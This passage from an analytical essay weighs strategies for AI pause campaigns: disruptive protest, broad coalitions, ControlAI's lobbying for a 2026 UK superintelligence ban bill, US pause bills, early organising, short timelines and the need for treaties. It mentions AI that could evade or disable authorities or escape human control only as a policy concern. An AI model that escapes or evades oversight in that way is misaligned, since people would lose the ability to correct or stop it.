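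AI doesn't clearly belong to either of the two groups of issues. AI regulation is about as popular as climate action, so disruptive protests for compulsory testing might be fairly safe. Loss of control is more like the issues animal advocates raise, since most people have thought little about it and many find it strange. Disruptive protests for a pause are therefore probably closer to the even split.

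AI campaigners have hardly tried disruption. Stop AI has blocked OpenAI's entrance. The hunger strikers of 2025 got news coverage but no commitment from a company. PauseAI doesn't let its members break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, it would be hard to find enough people for a long campaign of sit-ins.

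Stop AI and PauseAI have both condemned violence, and Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab warns that it can tarnish a whole movement. Evidence from the 1960s also suggests that violent protest lost votes for the protesters' own side.

### Broad coalitions

At the London march, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour and art, but had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug said campaigners did not have to choose between present and future harms. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, also supported the march.

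*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls for alliances with unions, churches and other movements, and says almost no major AI safety organisation except PauseAI has tried to build any. But potential allies may not want to organise around extinction. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants people to care about AI as something that affects their "material lives" rather than as an "abstract tech thing over there" (*Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, AI Now Institute).

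Anton Leicht and Minh Nguyen take the opposing view, that more popular causes would take over and change the demands. The London march shows how that could happen, because "slow down" can mean several incompatible things. A musician there wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI, while the illustrators wanted companies to stop using their work. A pause on training more capable models would give the illustrators nothing, because the image generators that copy them would stay in use. If a law instead made companies pay illustrators, those companies could still train whatever they liked.

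Rogers credits the climate movement's success partly to its shared goal. She suggests that AI groups meet regularly to look for a shared goal of their own, though she isn't sure they would find one. Felix de Simone says PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. Requiring this agreement protects the demand for a pause, but it also turns away many of the people a broad coalition is meant to attract.

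Scholars surveyed by Social Change Lab named internal conflict as the most common reason movements fail, closely followed by a lack of clear political objectives. A badly matched coalition is likely to have both problems.

Coalitions seem safest when they form around a single decision that every member wants for its own reasons. In 2025, children's charities, musicians, state officials and AI safety groups all opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it. They didn't have to agree about superintelligence, because each wanted to keep a different state law. Opposing a bill is easier than writing one together, but mandatory testing or whistleblower protection could attract a similar range of supporters. A coalition for a pause is harder to build, since few groups outside AI safety have their own reason to want one.

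### Persuading legislators directly

ControlAI mostly approaches politicians directly. Haas argues that uncertainty makes politicians turn to experts, and ControlAI relies on that uncertainty. By December 2025, over 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

In September 2026 ControlAI asked for much more: a ban on developing and using artificial superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for the ban, drafted by ControlAI, on 8 September. Three days later ControlAI published a letter from over 70 MPs and peers to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories, who came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

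The signatories asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Signing the letter committed them to very little, since it did not oblige them to vote against the government or withhold support on other matters. They made up only about 5% of the members of the two houses.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to pressure ministers. It expected this one to get little further than its second reading, due on 13 November. The government also rejected a milder measure, a "kill switch" for emergencies. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* says a Liberal Democrat peer had proposed adding it to a cybersecurity bill.

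The bill is more practical than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of the term, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can evade or disable the authorities. It would be hard to prove that a system met this definition before it was built, so much would depend on the bill's requirement that the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources used to build such a system. This could give pause groups something to ask officials to refuse, which they lack now but opponents of GM crops had.

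Two American legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, went further in September by introducing bills to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The House version, as described in the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would stop companies from training systems that use at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, which partly answers Leicht's objection that a movement would be stuck with an outdated number.

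Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, but that doesn't show that Sanders or Casar used it.

The Democrats' victory in November improved the chances of some AI legislation, but probably not of a pause. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Donald Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take 67 votes. Even if all 56 Democrats voted for the bill, it would need four Republicans to reach 60 and 11 to reach 67. Wiblin is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

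Even sympathetic legislators have other priorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

ControlAI has no mass following, but it got a national ban onto Parliament's agenda, which no march has done. However, backbenchers can sign in support with almost no effort or political risk. To pass the bill, ministers would have to give it parliamentary time and accept a conflict with the AI industry, which they are unlikely to do unless voters care about the issue.

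### Building organisations before a triggering event

The case for preparing early is that attention arrives suddenly and can pass before a group is ready, as the Dutch anti-nuclear movement found after Chernobyl. Similarly, of the organisational factors listed in Social Change Lab's survey, scholars rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to outside events highest, and decentralised decision-making lowest.

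PauseAI makes the same argument in a fundraising appeal, writing that the capacity to use a sudden opportunity "has to exist before the window opens". By the time of the appeal, it had run a campaign across 12 national groups and held a conference at the European Parliament. A reader commented on the appeal that PauseAI had money only until October, but its British and German branches were still organising protests in November.

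The summer of 2026 tested this preparation. PauseAI was ready to take in the hundreds of people who signed up each week, although there is no public record of how many became active. ControlAI's preparation is easier to judge, because it had spent well over a year getting to know parliamentarians and Sobel introduced its bill less than eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A group that started in July would have struggled to find a sponsor by then, let alone 70 signatories.

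Some preparation is inexpensive. When residents of Peculiar began opposing their data centre, a woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, gave them her campaign materials. AI groups could similarly keep draft laws, briefings and lists of willing experts ready.

Preparation can also fail to attract enough people. Supporters of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could pledge to join a march on Washington, which would go ahead only if 100,000 people signed up. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* put the number of pledges at a little over 1,000. Such a pledge takes few resources to run, and the organisers learned from it that they didn't yet have the numbers before they had booked anything.

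### Short timelines

Many pause campaigners expect superintelligence within a few years, far less time than British abolitionists and most other movements needed to win. Even a victory can take years to have any effect. Pi and colleagues describe a lawsuit over the formula Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets. It began in 2012 and led to a settlement in 2017, but the state had still not fully complied when they published their study in 2026.

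Movements can grow faster than this, as the nuclear freeze campaign did, but legislation usually takes longer. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and a binding American pause can't come before then unless he changes his mind or 11 Republican senators defy him. Coxon warned of a catastrophe by the end of the decade, which would leave less than two years after Trump's term ends.

Short timelines are a reason to prefer tactics that could work quickly, such as having a bill ready, but they don't make slow ones worthless. Suppose a campaign would succeed in 2035, and someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will have escaped human control by then. The campaign is worth 40% less to her than if she were sure there was time. That is a large reduction, but the doubts about whether most of these tactics work at all are just as large.

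Campaigners who predict a catastrophe by a specific date, such as 2031, also take a risk. If the date passes without one, opponents will quote the prediction against them, even if the danger has grown.

### The need for international agreement

Earlier movements could often win one country at a time, as opponents of GM crops did in Europe. Climate change needs an international agreement, but even a partial one helps, because countries that produce 80% of emissions can prevent a lot of warming without the rest. If four of the five leading AI developers paused, however, the fifth might still build a system that nobody could control a little later.

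Miotti accepts this and argues that only a worldwide ban would be enough. He wants the United States and its allies to seek agreements with other countries and to deter anyone who tries to build superintelligence anyway. Marches and letters in London can do little to persuade the Chinese government. The nuclear freeze campaign had a similar problem, because Soviet citizens could not protest freely and its supporters could influence only one side of the negotiations.

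Campaigners can still push their own governments to prepare for a pause treaty. Like the 1963 test ban, such a treaty would depend on what other countries could detect, in this case large training runs. If Britain monitored precursors under Sobel's bill, it would have to work out how to detect these runs at home, and could then offer the method to other governments.
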